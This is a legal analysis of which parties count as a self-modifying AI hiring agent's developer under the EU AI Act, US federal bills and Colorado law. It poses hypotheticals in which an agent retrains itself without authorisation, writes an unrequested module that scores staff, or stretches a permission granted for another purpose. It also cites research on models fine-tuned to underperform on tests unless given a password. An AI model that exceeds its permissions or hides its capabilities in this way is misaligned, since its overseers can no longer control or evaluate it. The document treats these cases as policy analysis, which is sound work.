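| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year; register; report on internal use |
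| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to assess whether its safety measures are adequate, at least every six months |

A company must pass both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. AI spending means amounts "paid or incurred" for training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, so the bill for the hiring agent's large run would count as C's spending even if no one at C ordered the run or knew about it. But that $17 million bill is 1.7 per cent of the $1 billion needed for the large tier, and three years of nightly fine-tuning would add about $1.5 million.

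The June draft based its tiers on revenue alone and classed any frontier developer with more than $500 million a year as large. If the agent's run had made a retailer with $600 million in annual sales a frontier developer, the draft would have required the retailer to have a safety framework and twice-yearly checks by a licensed verifier. Under the FRONTIER Act, the retailer would stay in the lowest tier. That seems the better result, since retail sales are a very poor measure of how dangerous a company's AI is.

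Under the FRONTIER Act, any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident, whereas SB 53 covers such a modification only if it results in death or bodily injury. A frontier developer whose agent retrained itself without permission would have to report the retraining under the FRONTIER Act within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If the developer had given the agent general permission to retrain, however, no individual change would be unauthorised.

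The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but could not lower them. This makes sense if training keeps getting more expensive, but less sense if better methods let companies build equally capable models with less computing, as Kaplan's December disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models suggests.

### Emergency orders that follow a model through its changes

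The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power, which is not in the June draft, would apply to any frontier developer regardless of its revenue or spending.

A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too close to wait. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at that time. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks one could go to prison for up to ten years.

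Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers "any model produced by modification of the weights or parameters" of the named model. The bill lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and merging as examples. It also extends the order to later models trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs. A model that retrained itself would therefore remain under the order, and nobody would have to decide whether it was a new model. The order would also still apply if the scaffold were rewritten, because it restricts use of the model inside the scaffold.

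The bill is narrower about who must obey an order. An order binds the named developer, its affiliates and their successors, along with anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. If the Secretary issued an order against A over a published frontier model, the order would cover C's retrained copy but probably would not bind C, which has never dealt with A. The Secretary would need a separate order against C, which is possible only if C is itself a frontier developer.

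### The case for regulating the company

AI policy researcher Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) that duties should depend on features of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development, instead of features of each model. A regulator would then not have to decide when a changed model becomes a new one.

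Tying duties to the company has an advantage when a model modifies itself inside an AI laboratory. If a model retrains itself every night on its developer's computers, the European Union's high-risk rules raise the question of whether each change, or the sum of them, was substantial. Under a company-based law, the laboratory's duties stay the same after each retraining. The duties also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases, and self-improving systems may well appear first among these.

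Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, makes a different argument in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. He says that tying coverage to large research investments spares start-ups the burden of rules meant for "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models.

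The FRONTIER Act only partly follows Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, because it does not cover a company until that company has trained a frontier model, however much it spends. The basic report also depends on whether a model is new or substantially modified. The rules for very large developers, which apply only to companies with at least $10 billion in AI spending, come closer. Under those rules, a licensed verifier must send an extra report within seven days of determining that its earlier findings no longer hold, for example because of "emergent model capabilities". That test fits self-modification well because it depends on whether the earlier findings still hold, not on who changed the model or how.

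Company-based rules also rely heavily on what companies disclose about themselves. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online critique of the bill, points out that the FRONTIER Act left out the June draft's whistleblower protections, although employees could still use the Act's confidential reporting channel. If an agent changed itself inside a company, its employees might be the only ones to notice.

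### Small operators and published weights

A dangerous change can be cheap. Someone with a published model and a few thousand dollars could let an agent fine-tune it for cyberattacks and stay far below the spending thresholds. Supporters of the thresholds can reply that regulating rich companies is enough, because frontier abilities come from the original training, which only those companies can afford. This reply works when the company keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off access.

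Placing duties on the company works much less well once it has published the model's weights. A cannot see what C's agent does to A's model, and no duty placed on A can change that. The FRONTIER Act requires a report for a new model and again for a later release of its weights, which is the last moment when the developer still has control. But the only risk assessments the report must include are those made under a safety framework, and developers below the large tier do not need a framework. A small company could therefore publish a frontier model's weights with a report that covers the model's languages and intended uses but does not assess catastrophic risk.

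Companies can also get around the tiers by splitting the work with unaffiliated companies. The bill adds together the spending of affiliated companies, which stops a large company from hiding its research in subsidiaries. But it counts the spending of unaffiliated companies separately, so A's training costs are never added to C's.

### The hiring agent and two versions of firm A

The table shows how A's duties for the model inside the hiring agent depend on A's size. In the first case, A is a small laboratory with $60 million in revenue over three years (about $20 million a year) and $300 million in AI spending over the same period. In the second, A is a large company with $12 billion in revenue and $15 billion in AI spending over three years, and it has trained another model with well over 10^26 FLOP. The table also includes a variation in which the model inside the hiring agent took slightly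 more computing to train.

| Version of A | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Small A, model of 9×10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Small A, model of 1.1×10^26 FLOP | None, because its revenue is too low | A basic report before publication, and incident reports |
| Giant A, model of 9×10^25 FLOP | None for this model | None for this model |
| Giant A, model of 1.1×10^26 FLOP | A safety framework, reports and licensed checks | The duties of all three tiers |

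For the model in the original scenario, A's wealth makes no difference. Giant A would have many duties because of its other model, but the framework and the reports concern frontier models, and the model it published is 10 per cent below the threshold. A law based only on company spending would cover giant A's handling of both models, including its decision to publish the smaller one, but it would still not cover small A.

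Firm B, which sells the hiring agent, has no duties unless writing the software that starts a training run counts as having "initiated the training". C's duties depend on how a court reads the definition of a frontier developer. On the narrow reading, the bill covers neither C nor anyone else involved with the retrained model. On the broad reading, C is in the lowest tier. As under SB 53, it would not have to produce a report on a model that only it uses, but it would have to report critical safety incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each day of a violation, and unlike SB 53, the bill does not exempt small developers from fines.

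Under the broad reading, the Secretary could also order C to stop using the model. The hiring agent is unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, for which the bill uses the same harm thresholds as SB 53. But for a more dangerous agent, this power over small operators may be more useful than the reports.

### What states could still do

Both texts would pre-empt some state AI laws, meaning that states could not apply them. The June draft would have barred any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) highlighted the ban's three-year limit, which also applied to the draft's main duties. According to a document from Trahan's office that Roll Call cited, the ban would have covered a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, as well as the frontier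 laws of California, New York and Illinois.

The June draft defined "developer" separately for this ban, and its definition comes closer to addressing self-modification than anything in the FRONTIER Act. A person who fine-tunes or substantially modifies an existing model's weights "is a developer of that fine-tuned artificial intelligence model". Under this definition, C would probably be the hiring agent's developer if a manager at C had ordered the retraining. If nobody ordered it, the definition still requires a person who did the fine-tuning. Either way, being classed as a developer would have shielded C from state law without giving it any federal duties.

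The June draft also let states regulate what happens after deployment, but that period is hard to define for an agent that retrains itself each night while in use. Each night's training happens after the old weights are deployed but before the new ones are. A state's power to regulate that training would depend on whether the retrained model counted as a new model, which is the question that company-based regulation is supposed to avoid.

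The FRONTIER Act's ban is narrower but has no expiry date. It stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting concerning catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. A state might argue that a law already in force imposes no new obligations. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcomed the "narrower preemption" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

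California probably could not close its own gap by requiring companies to report all training that runs on computers they rent. But the cap on recursive self-improvement that the governor's office recommended in November seems to fall outside the three areas, since it is neither a disclosure rule nor an audit. Ordinary state laws on hiring discrimination would also survive.

The ban protects more companies than the bill regulates. It covers any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, even for internal use, unless the entity is "solely a deployer". Once C's agent starts retraining the model, C may no longer be solely a deployer. The ban could then protect C from state rules on catastrophic risk even if C is too small, or uses too little computing, to have federal duties under the bill.

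### Where the proposals stand

Six representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and the House sent it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), showed no further action as of September. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The Senate's proposal is known only from press reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report based on Senate aides and other people close to the talks. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court.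 The bill would also override state AI laws. It is unclear from the reported terms who would count as a developer. A power to block releases also may not cover a model that changes after release.

Two more House proposals appeared on 19 November. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for a broader safety bill, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Summaries and outlines rarely settle a case like C's, because the answer can depend on a short phrase such as "the person has used".

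## Colorado's test of an intentional and substantial modification

Colorado regulates AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a developer as a person doing business in the state that "develops or intentionally and substantially modifies" an AI system. The law depends partly on whether somebody changed the system on purpose, not on how much computing a developer used or how large the developer is.

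That act never took effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), it was due to start on 30 June 2026, but on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. For the hiring agent, we assume that firms A, B and C all do business in Colorado and that C hires people there.

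### The 2024 act and systems that keep learning

Under SB 24-205, an intentional and substantial modification was a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of their age, race, disability or another protected characteristic. Anyone who made such a change to a high-risk system became a developer and had to take reasonable care to protect people from that risk. The definition did not release the first developer, so B and C could both have been developers of C's copy.

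The act made an exception for changes that came from a system's own learning, if they met four conditions:

1. The system continued to learn after a deployer received it or began using it.
2. The change resulted from that learning.
3. The deployer, or a contractor working for it, had predetermined the change when completing its first impact assessment.
4. The system's technical documentation included the change.

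This resembles the EU's rule on pre-determined changes, except that the provider does the planning in the EU, while the deployer would have done it in Colorado. A plan that B wrote for itself would not have been enough. Retailer C would have had to assess in advance how nightly retraining might change a model it did not build, or hire B to do so. This made some sense, because the agent would have learned from C's own hiring decisions.

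The exception also suggests that lawmakers thought a change could be "deliberate" even if the company chose only the process that produced it. A company that plans nightly retraining, for example, does not choose the particular changes that result. If such changes could never be deliberate, lawmakers would have had little reason to exempt them. This is weak evidence, because legislatures sometimes add exceptions just to avoid doubt.

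### Three ways to become a developer under the new law

SB 26-189 regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which processes personal data to produce scores, rankings or other output used in decisions about individuals. An ADMT is "covered" if it materially influences a consequential decision, such as whether to hire someone. A person doing business in Colorado can become a developer by:

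- developing a covered ADMT, or selling, licensing or otherwise making one commercially available
- developing a component meant for use in a covered ADMT
- intentionally and substantially modifying an ADMT "such that it becomes a covered ADMT".

B is a developer by the first route. A probably is not, because it published a general-purpose model and did not design or market it for hiring. The law also excludes the maker of a component if someone built the component into a covered ADMT without the maker's actual knowledge.

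An intentional and substantial modification is now a deliberate change that materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. The definition no longer considers whether the change creates a new risk of discrimination. The learning exception is also gone, though there is less need for it because retraining usually changes how an agent does its job without changing the job itself. If learning did lead the agent into a new use, C could no longer rely on having planned for it.

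The table shows how the two acts would treat three of the hiring agent's changes.

| Change | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A rewritten prompt favours local applicants | A modification if deliberate, since it could foreseeably disadvantage some ethnic groups | Not a modification, because the use is still hiring |
| 2. A new module scores staff for promotion | A modification if deliberate, since nobody has tested the scores for bias | A modification if deliberate, because the use has changed |
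| 3. Nightly retraining | Exempt if C predetermined and documented it | Normally not a modification |

Intent would therefore have mattered for the first two changes under the 2024 act, but it matters only for the promotion module under the new act.

### Whether switching on self-improvement is enough

Suppose C switches on the agent's self-improvement feature in March to get better shortlists, and the agent writes the promotion module in April. On a narrow reading of "intentionally", C has not intentionally modified the agent, because nobody at C chose to have staff scored for promotion. The wording supports this reading, since a developer must "intentionally" modify the system, and the definition refers to "a deliberate change", not to a deliberate decision to allow changes.

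On a broad reading, C made its deliberate change in March by turning on self-improvement, which changes the agent's configuration. The statute requires only that a deliberate change "results in" a materially different use, even if nobody wanted that use. This argument has some merit, but it needs a limit, because the module is also a result of C's decision to install the agent at all. A court might limit it to foreseeable results. C could then be responsible for a new tool if it had let the agent write tools, but not for a training program that the agent installed with permission meant for another job.

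The broad reading also applies only if C changed a setting. If B sold the agent with self-improvement already on, C changed nothing, and B was the developer anyway.

When nobody foresaw a change, the narrow reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "intentionally", but it gives companies a reason not to review their systems' edits. C has clearly intended the change if a manager reads each proposed edit and approves the promotion module, but under the narrow reading it has not if it lets every edit go live unread. A court could reduce this problem by treating a deliberate refusal to review edits as intent, as courts sometimes do in other areas of law.

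The broad reading gives companies a reason to buy agents with narrow permissions or leave self-improvement off. But under that reading, a small business could also count as a developer because it accepted a recommended setting it didn't understand.

### How a change can end up without a developer

C would probably escape developer status even if a manager had ordered the promotion module in writing. The third route covers modifications that turn an ADMT into a covered one, and the hiring agent was covered from the start. SB 26-189 also excludes a person that develops and uses an ADMT for internal purposes and does not make it available to anyone else for consequential decisions, and C uses the agent only on its own applicants and staff.

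B's position depends on a different exclusion, under which an earlier developer stops being one if an unaffiliated person modifies the covered ADMT in a way that changes its use. The modification need not be intentional, and the modifier need not become a developer. Under the EU's high-risk rules, by contrast, B loses its duties only when another party takes them over.

If C's manager orders the module, the law therefore seems to release B, at least for C's copy, without making C a developer. If the agent writes the module unprompted, no person has modified anything on the narrow reading, and B remains the developer. But B's disclosure duties cover only uses for which someone marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the agent, so B would probably owe C no disclosures about promotion. The broad reading makes the unprompted case worse, because if switching on self-improvement counts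 as a modification by C, it releases B and C still isn't a developer.

C remains a deployer in all these cases. It must tell staff before the scores materially influence a decision about them, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, let them correct their data, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. These duties probably apply to promotions. The law covers employment opportunities that "may create" an employer-employee relationship, which a promotion does not do, but it also lists "employment" itself, counts employees as consumers and covers decisions about compensation. A member of staff who misses a promotion would therefore have somebody to complain to, but nobody would have a developer's duty to document the module's known limitations or explain how to monitor it.

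Intent matters more when a system was not covered at first, as with the general office assistant that starts ranking job applicants. The third route to developer status covers that change only if a person made it intentionally. The assistant may not even be an ADMT, because SB 26-189 excludes technology that answers consumers' questions or makes recommendations in natural language if its usage policy prohibits consequential decisions and no person has marketed, configured or intended it for such decisions. If the assistant began ranking applicants without anyone intending it, the law could leave it uncovered until somebody at C decided to rely on the rankings.

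### Whether the duty to give notice fills the gap

A developer must, within a reasonable time, tell each deployer of its covered ADMT about intentional and substantial modifications and "material updates". A material update is a new version, including new model parameters or default settings, that the developer knows or should know is likely to materially affect the stated intended use or the output relevant to the intended use. The definition does not require intent, so it could include rewritten prompts and nightly retraining.

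The duty works fairly well if B hosts the agent and can see every version. B can publish release notes, as long as it also tells each deployer directly that they are out. But when the agent runs on computers that C rents, B must give notice of changes it cannot see to C, which already has the changed copy. The notice provisions do not require C to tell B anything.

B should know that a self-rewriting agent will rewrite itself, as C could argue, but this supports requiring one general warning rather than a notice of each change. B would have to give much of that warning at the time of sale, when it must describe the agent's known limitations and explain how to monitor it.

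The promotion module may fall outside the notice duty because it does not affect the output used for hiring, B's stated intended use is still hiring, and, on the narrow reading, nobody deliberately made the change. Even if the duty applies, B has to inform C but does not have to test the changed agent. The duty can help C discover some changes, but it does not make anyone a new developer.

### Sharing fault for discrimination

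The rejected 56-year-old shop assistant, who had no claim under the EU's product liability directive, could sue under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law. SB 26-189 confirms that a court may hold a developer or a deployer liable in such a case, and requires the court to divide liability between them according to their relative fault. If the damages were $100,000 and the court found B 60 per cent at fault, B would owe $60,000 and C $40,000. The new law doesn't make either firm liable for the other's share, although existing law might. If B were bankrupt, the applicant could be left with $40,000, whereas the AI LEAD Act proposed in Congress could make C pay the whole amount.

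A developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". This limit would not protect B if the agent's rewritten prompts led it to reject older applicants, because C was using the agent for hiring, as B intended. It would probably protect B if the promotion module discriminated against C's staff.

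That protection depends on what B has written about its product. Any one item in the list is enough, so an advertisement promising help with "every staffing decision" could make B liable for promotion decisions too. B therefore has a reason to describe the agent's uses narrowly in Colorado, whereas in the EU it has a reason to describe planned changes broadly. A company selling the same agent in both places would have to word its manual carefully to do both.

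C cannot defend itself by blaming the agent, since using an ADMT is not a defence to discrimination. The law also voids contract terms that make B or C cover the other's liability for its own discriminatory acts. However, a developer that met its disclosure duties can still be covered for uses it did not intend.

Dividing fault suits self-modification better than the definition of a developer does. A court could weigh B's failure to build in a test for age bias against C's failure to check its shortlists, without deciding which of them "made" the change. But SB 26-189 does not list factors for weighing fault, and a court would divide it only after somebody has suffered discrimination and sued.

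### The attorney general's rules and xAI's lawsuit

The attorney general must adopt rules on disclosures and consumer rights by 1 January 2027. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came out in August. It did not define an intentional and substantial modification, but it added a "midstream developer", a company that builds someone else's covered ADMT into its own covered product and supplies that product to others. A midstream developer must collect the original developer's documentation and pass it on when the customer further configures the product before deploying it. The duty therefore does not address an agent that reconfigures itself after deployment.

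The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) also invited comments on who should have the deployer's duties when a staffing agency runs an ADMT and an employer relies on its output. That resembles the split between B and C, but the question is about who operates the system, not who changed it.

The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Business groups there wanted more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined two other groups in urging stronger rules. The department does not appear to have issued final rules since. The law firm blog Byte Back (2026) notes that the statute's main duties will apply on 1 January whether or not the rules are ready.

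Intent may also matter in enforcement. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), which sets out the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objections, reports that the attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber complained that this promise is not binding. If the attorney general keeps to it, a company that never noticed its agent's changes is unlikely to be an early target. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies will normally get 60 days to correct a violation the attorney general considers correctable, unless they violated the law knowingly or repeatedly.

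The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to stop the 2024 act, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the case could delay the replacement too. The case was still pending in early October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. There is no sign that it has changed the replacement's starting date. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave that date as 1 January. The FRONTIER Act's ban on some state AI laws would probably not cover the replacement.

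## Seven rules for deciding who the developer is

The laws and bills hold different parties responsible for the hiring agent's four changes. The table below assumes that firm B sold the agent with self-improvement switched on and can still update it, that retailer C used it as sold, and that Congress has passed both bills. The last column makes the same assumptions, except that a manager at C ordered the promotion module.

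| Law or bill | 1. Rewritten prompts and tools | 2. Promotion module | 3. Nightly fine-tuning | 4. Large training run | Change 2, if C's manager ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | B | B | B | B | C |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Nobody new | Nobody new | Nobody new | Unclear: C or nobody new | Nobody new |
| EU product liability | B | B | B | B | Probably B |
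| AI LEAD Act (US bill) | B | B | B | B | C |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Probably nobody | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Unclear: C or nobody | Nobody |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | B | B | B | B | Nobody |

"Nobody new" means that firm A remains the only provider of its own model. Under the AI LEAD Act, C might also count as a developer if it owns its copy.

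B is responsible under the laws that go by the product it sold. Under the laws that go by computing power, usually nobody is responsible, because three of the changes use little or none. The answers vary most in the last column, from C under the EU's high-risk rules to nobody in Colorado.

A legislature that wanted a clearer answer could choose from at least seven rules, and companies would adapt to whichever one it chose. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how firms might escape the AI Act's duties while obeying its wording, a practice it calls "avoision". Most of its examples are predictions based on how companies responded to older laws, since there was little evidence about the AI Act itself. Firms have a clear motive, because compliance can cost up to €400,000 or add up to 17 per cent to development costs, according to estimates the paper cites.

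### The original provider stays responsible

The simplest rule makes B responsible for whatever its agent becomes, based only on whose name was on the version first sold. EU product liability law comes closest to this rule, since B generally stays liable while it can update the agent.

The best argument for the rule is that B designed the limits on what the agent can change, and can improve them for all its customers at once. If B is responsible for every later version, it has a reason to sell an agent that changes only in ways B has tested.

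B already has to watch for changes to some extent. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* describes monitoring under the AI Act as a continuous check on whether a system still meets its requirements, including a check for substantial modifications. B can do this well if it hosts the agent. If five hundred copies run on customers' machines, B's ability to prevent harm depends mostly on what it built before the sale.

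Yew and colleagues expect providers to define their systems' intended uses narrowly, so that a customer who uses a system for anything else takes over the provider's duties. A rule that never transferred those duties would remove that incentive. But B could still sell the agent through a subsidiary with few assets and close the subsidiary when claims arrived.

The rule is hardest to defend when a customer removes B's safeguards. Suppose a manager at C deletes the acceptance test, against B's instructions, and the agent starts rejecting older applicants. B would be responsible for a decision it had forbidden and could not reverse. Most people would want an exception here, but an exception would again require deciding who made the change.

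### Whoever authorised self-modification is responsible

Responsibility could instead go to whoever permitted the agent to change itself. No law in these cases adopts this rule outright. The AI LEAD Act comes fairly close, because a deployer's change does not count as a substantial modification if the developer authorised or reasonably anticipated it. The broad reading of Colorado's law rests on a similar idea, since it treats switching on self-improvement as a deliberate change in itself.

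Lu's experiments with narrower editing permissions suggest that the person who grants permission can prevent a lot of harm by granting less. An authorisation rule also suits agents that nobody supervises. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) imagines a founder who staffs a company with AI agents, gives them initial instructions and then leaves them alone. It points out that it would be hard to hold the founder vicariously liable, as an employer is for an employee. Under an authorisation rule, a court could look at what the founder allowed the agents to do, without treating the agents as employees.

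Companies could evade the rule through default settings. B could ship the agent with self-improvement off and recommend turning it on during setup, so that C would become the developer by clicking "accept". A law could reduce this problem by counting a customer's permission only for the kinds of change the seller clearly described.

It is harder to decide when the agent uses a permission given for another purpose, for example when it is allowed to install software and uses that permission to retrain itself. Counting the retraining as authorised makes almost any permission unlimited, but counting it as unauthorised means that no one is its author.

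### Whoever operates the agent at the time is responsible

People already apply this rule to ordinary tools. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues describe how the operator is usually responsible for a machine that works as specified, while the manufacturer may be responsible when it does not, as when a car's brakes fail. In 2020, the European Parliament voted 626 to 25 to ask for rules on claims against the operators of AI systems (*Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*).

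The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* supports the same conclusion. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, describe how a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable after its website chatbot gave a customer misleading information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's attempt to present the chatbot as a separate agent. Hacker and Holweg also propose that, by default, an agent's contracts should bind the party that deploys it.

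This rule treats whoever was running the agent when the change took effect as the developer. That party can usually switch the agent off faster than anyone else, which is a strong reason to give it some duties. However, it may not know when to switch the agent off. C, for example, can see its shortlists, but as a shoe seller it cannot easily judge a retrained model.

Hacker and Holweg describe a similar mismatch in existing law. A company that uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose can become its provider, but the model maker has the facts the company needs about the training data. The Act already includes a duty to cooperate with new providers, and Hacker and Holweg would extend it to the makers of general-purpose models.

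Vendors would like this rule because it moves their duties to their customers. Yew and colleagues recall that Microsoft argued, under EU data protection law, that schools were responsible for telling students about their data. An operator could then shift those duties to a company with no assets by having it run the agent. The rule would be least fair to a small buyer that followed the manual exactly, since the buyer would answer for changes that B's product was designed to make.

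### Whoever makes a change above a measured size is responsible

This rule depends on a number, and the European Commission's one-third test for general-purpose models is its clearest example. A company that calculates the number in advance can cancel the run if it doesn't want the duties. The responsible party can therefore prevent the harm, as long as a person planned the run.

Measured thresholds affect which kind of change a company chooses. Yew and colleagues suggest that a deployer might alter an agent's prompts instead of fine-tuning its model, and then argue that it has made no substantial modification, even if the effect is the same. How good this argument is depends on the law:

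- Under the EU's high-risk rules it is weak, because a one-line prompt that excludes older applicants affects compliance as surely as retraining does. The deployer would be relying on the vagueness of the standard.
- Under a compute threshold it is simply correct, since a new prompt uses no training compute.

Self-modifying agents make this route even more attractive because they can improve a lot without any training, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. A company could lock its agent's weights, let it rewrite everything else, and use zero training FLOP indefinitely. Such edits are easier to review than new weights, but the rule would exempt the company even if nobody reviewed them.

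Developers can keep the number low in other ways. Yew and colleagues mention distillation, which uses a large model to train a smaller one below the threshold. A developer could also spread training across many devices, which makes the total hard to measure and gives the developer an excuse for not knowing it.

Measuring behaviour would catch changes that use no compute, but companies could choose flattering tests or make a model underperform on purpose. Yew and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning can make GPT-4's and Claude's scores on a benchmark depend on a password. They compare this with the devices Volkswagen used to reduce its cars' emissions during tests.

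The hardest case for a threshold is still the small change with a large effect, such as a little fine-tuning on skewed hiring data.

### Duties follow the company's size

Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, which the FRONTIER Act partly adopts, a fact in the company's accounts determines who counts as the developer, so there is no need to decide when a changed model becomes a new one.

Leibo and colleagues add some support. Large models are expensive to train and come from a few identifiable companies, so these companies are easier to hold accountable than the many agents that run on their models. A model maker could also refuse to serve an agent without a valid registration, though it loses that power once it publishes the model's weights.

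Any sharp boundary between categories gives companies a reason to redesign their products to fall on the favorable side. Yew and colleagues describe how Chrysler built a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck under environmental rules. Chrysler imported it as a passenger car to lower the tax, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a truck. An AI company near a spending threshold could similarly stay under it by getting an unaffiliated partner to pay for part of its training.

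The rule identifies a developer for the hiring agent only if one of the three firms is large enough. Its hardest case is still a small operator making a cheap but dangerous change.

### Responsibility is shared by degree of control

This rule fits best with how companies build agents. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, gives the example of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which combines a model, an application built around it and settings that the user controls. Different parties can be responsible for each, and all three affect the risk. Colorado comes closest to this rule by dividing liability for discrimination according to fault.

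This rule depends on how far each party could have changed the outcome. Leibo and colleagues compare this with credit assignment in machine learning, the problem of identifying which parts of a system caused a mistake so that training can correct them. Courts can do something similar after an accident, though with far less data.

Sharing liability can weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a yearly check of the hiring agent costs €40,000 and would prevent €100,000 of expected harm. A firm liable for all the harm would pay for the check. If A, B and C are each liable for a third, the check saves each only €33,333, so none will pay for it alone. They could split the cost by contract, but A and C have no contract with each other. A court could also correct the incentive by assigning more of the liability to the firm that should have done the check, if the firms could predict which one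 that would be.

A firm could also lower its share by giving up control. Yew and colleagues describe companies that move data processing onto users' devices and so avoid some duties under data protection law. B might stop collecting logs from customers' copies, then say it could not have known about the copies' changes. Courts would need to consider how much control B had and how much it could reasonably have kept. The hardest case is a change that needed a small contribution from everyone, such as a weakness in A's model, a broad permission from B and an unmonitored budget at C.

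### Oversight of the layer that coordinates agents

Hacker and Holweg look for control more specifically in the coordinating agent that many systems contain. This agent breaks a job into parts, gives each part to a specialised agent, maintains their shared memory and has another agent check the work. A fault in the coordinator can spread to every agent under it. In a self-modifying system, the coordinator may also decide which changes to keep.

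The abstract calls for "a fundamental shift in oversight" toward the coordinating, or "orchestration", layer. The paper itself more cautiously considers a new legal category for agents that many companies build into their own products, such as a "person evaluator" for hiring, school admissions and medical triage. An "Article 25 for agents" would make whoever assembles such an agent its provider, with duties to manage the risks of its tools, autonomy and long chains of actions.

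There are good arguments for and against adding rules for agents. Dealing with a shared risk once, at the source, takes less work than dealing with it in every product that contains the agent. Some risky agents also fall outside the current rules. Hacker and Holweg imagine a coding agent that installs security updates on laptops worldwide. It is not in any high-risk category and might run on a model too small for the Act's model duties to apply. But much of the risk comes from the underlying model, which the Act already covers, and cybersecurity and liability laws cover part of the problem too. Another layer of rules would also burden small firms. Hacker and Holweg conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform.

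The new category would help when a general coding assistant rewrites its own scaffold, which at present may give nobody new provider duties. It would do this by naming whoever first assembled the agent, so it applies the original-provider rule to another layer. If the coordinator later assembled a new agent by itself, there would be no person or company to name, and the gap would return.

### No changed version runs until someone accepts it

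The last rule would stop a changed agent from running until a named person accepted the new version and became its developer. That person could be a company, acting through an authorised employee.

No law covered here goes this far. The FDA's change plans come closest, since a medical device maker needs a new submission for a change outside the authorised plan. Hacker and Holweg's proposals on contracts include a related idea, a list of acts that no agent may perform alone, such as selling a company's core assets or making commitments above about €1 million. A legislature could extend such a list to cover accepting a changed version of an agent.

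In its strongest form, the rule ensures that a new version has a developer before it goes into use. Nobody has to work out afterwards who intended what, and whoever is asked to accept a version can refuse a bad one. The rule also lets the parties bargain. If nobody at C can evaluate the retrained model, C can pay B to test and accept it, and B then becomes the developer of a version it has examined. If neither firm will accept the new version, the old one keeps running.

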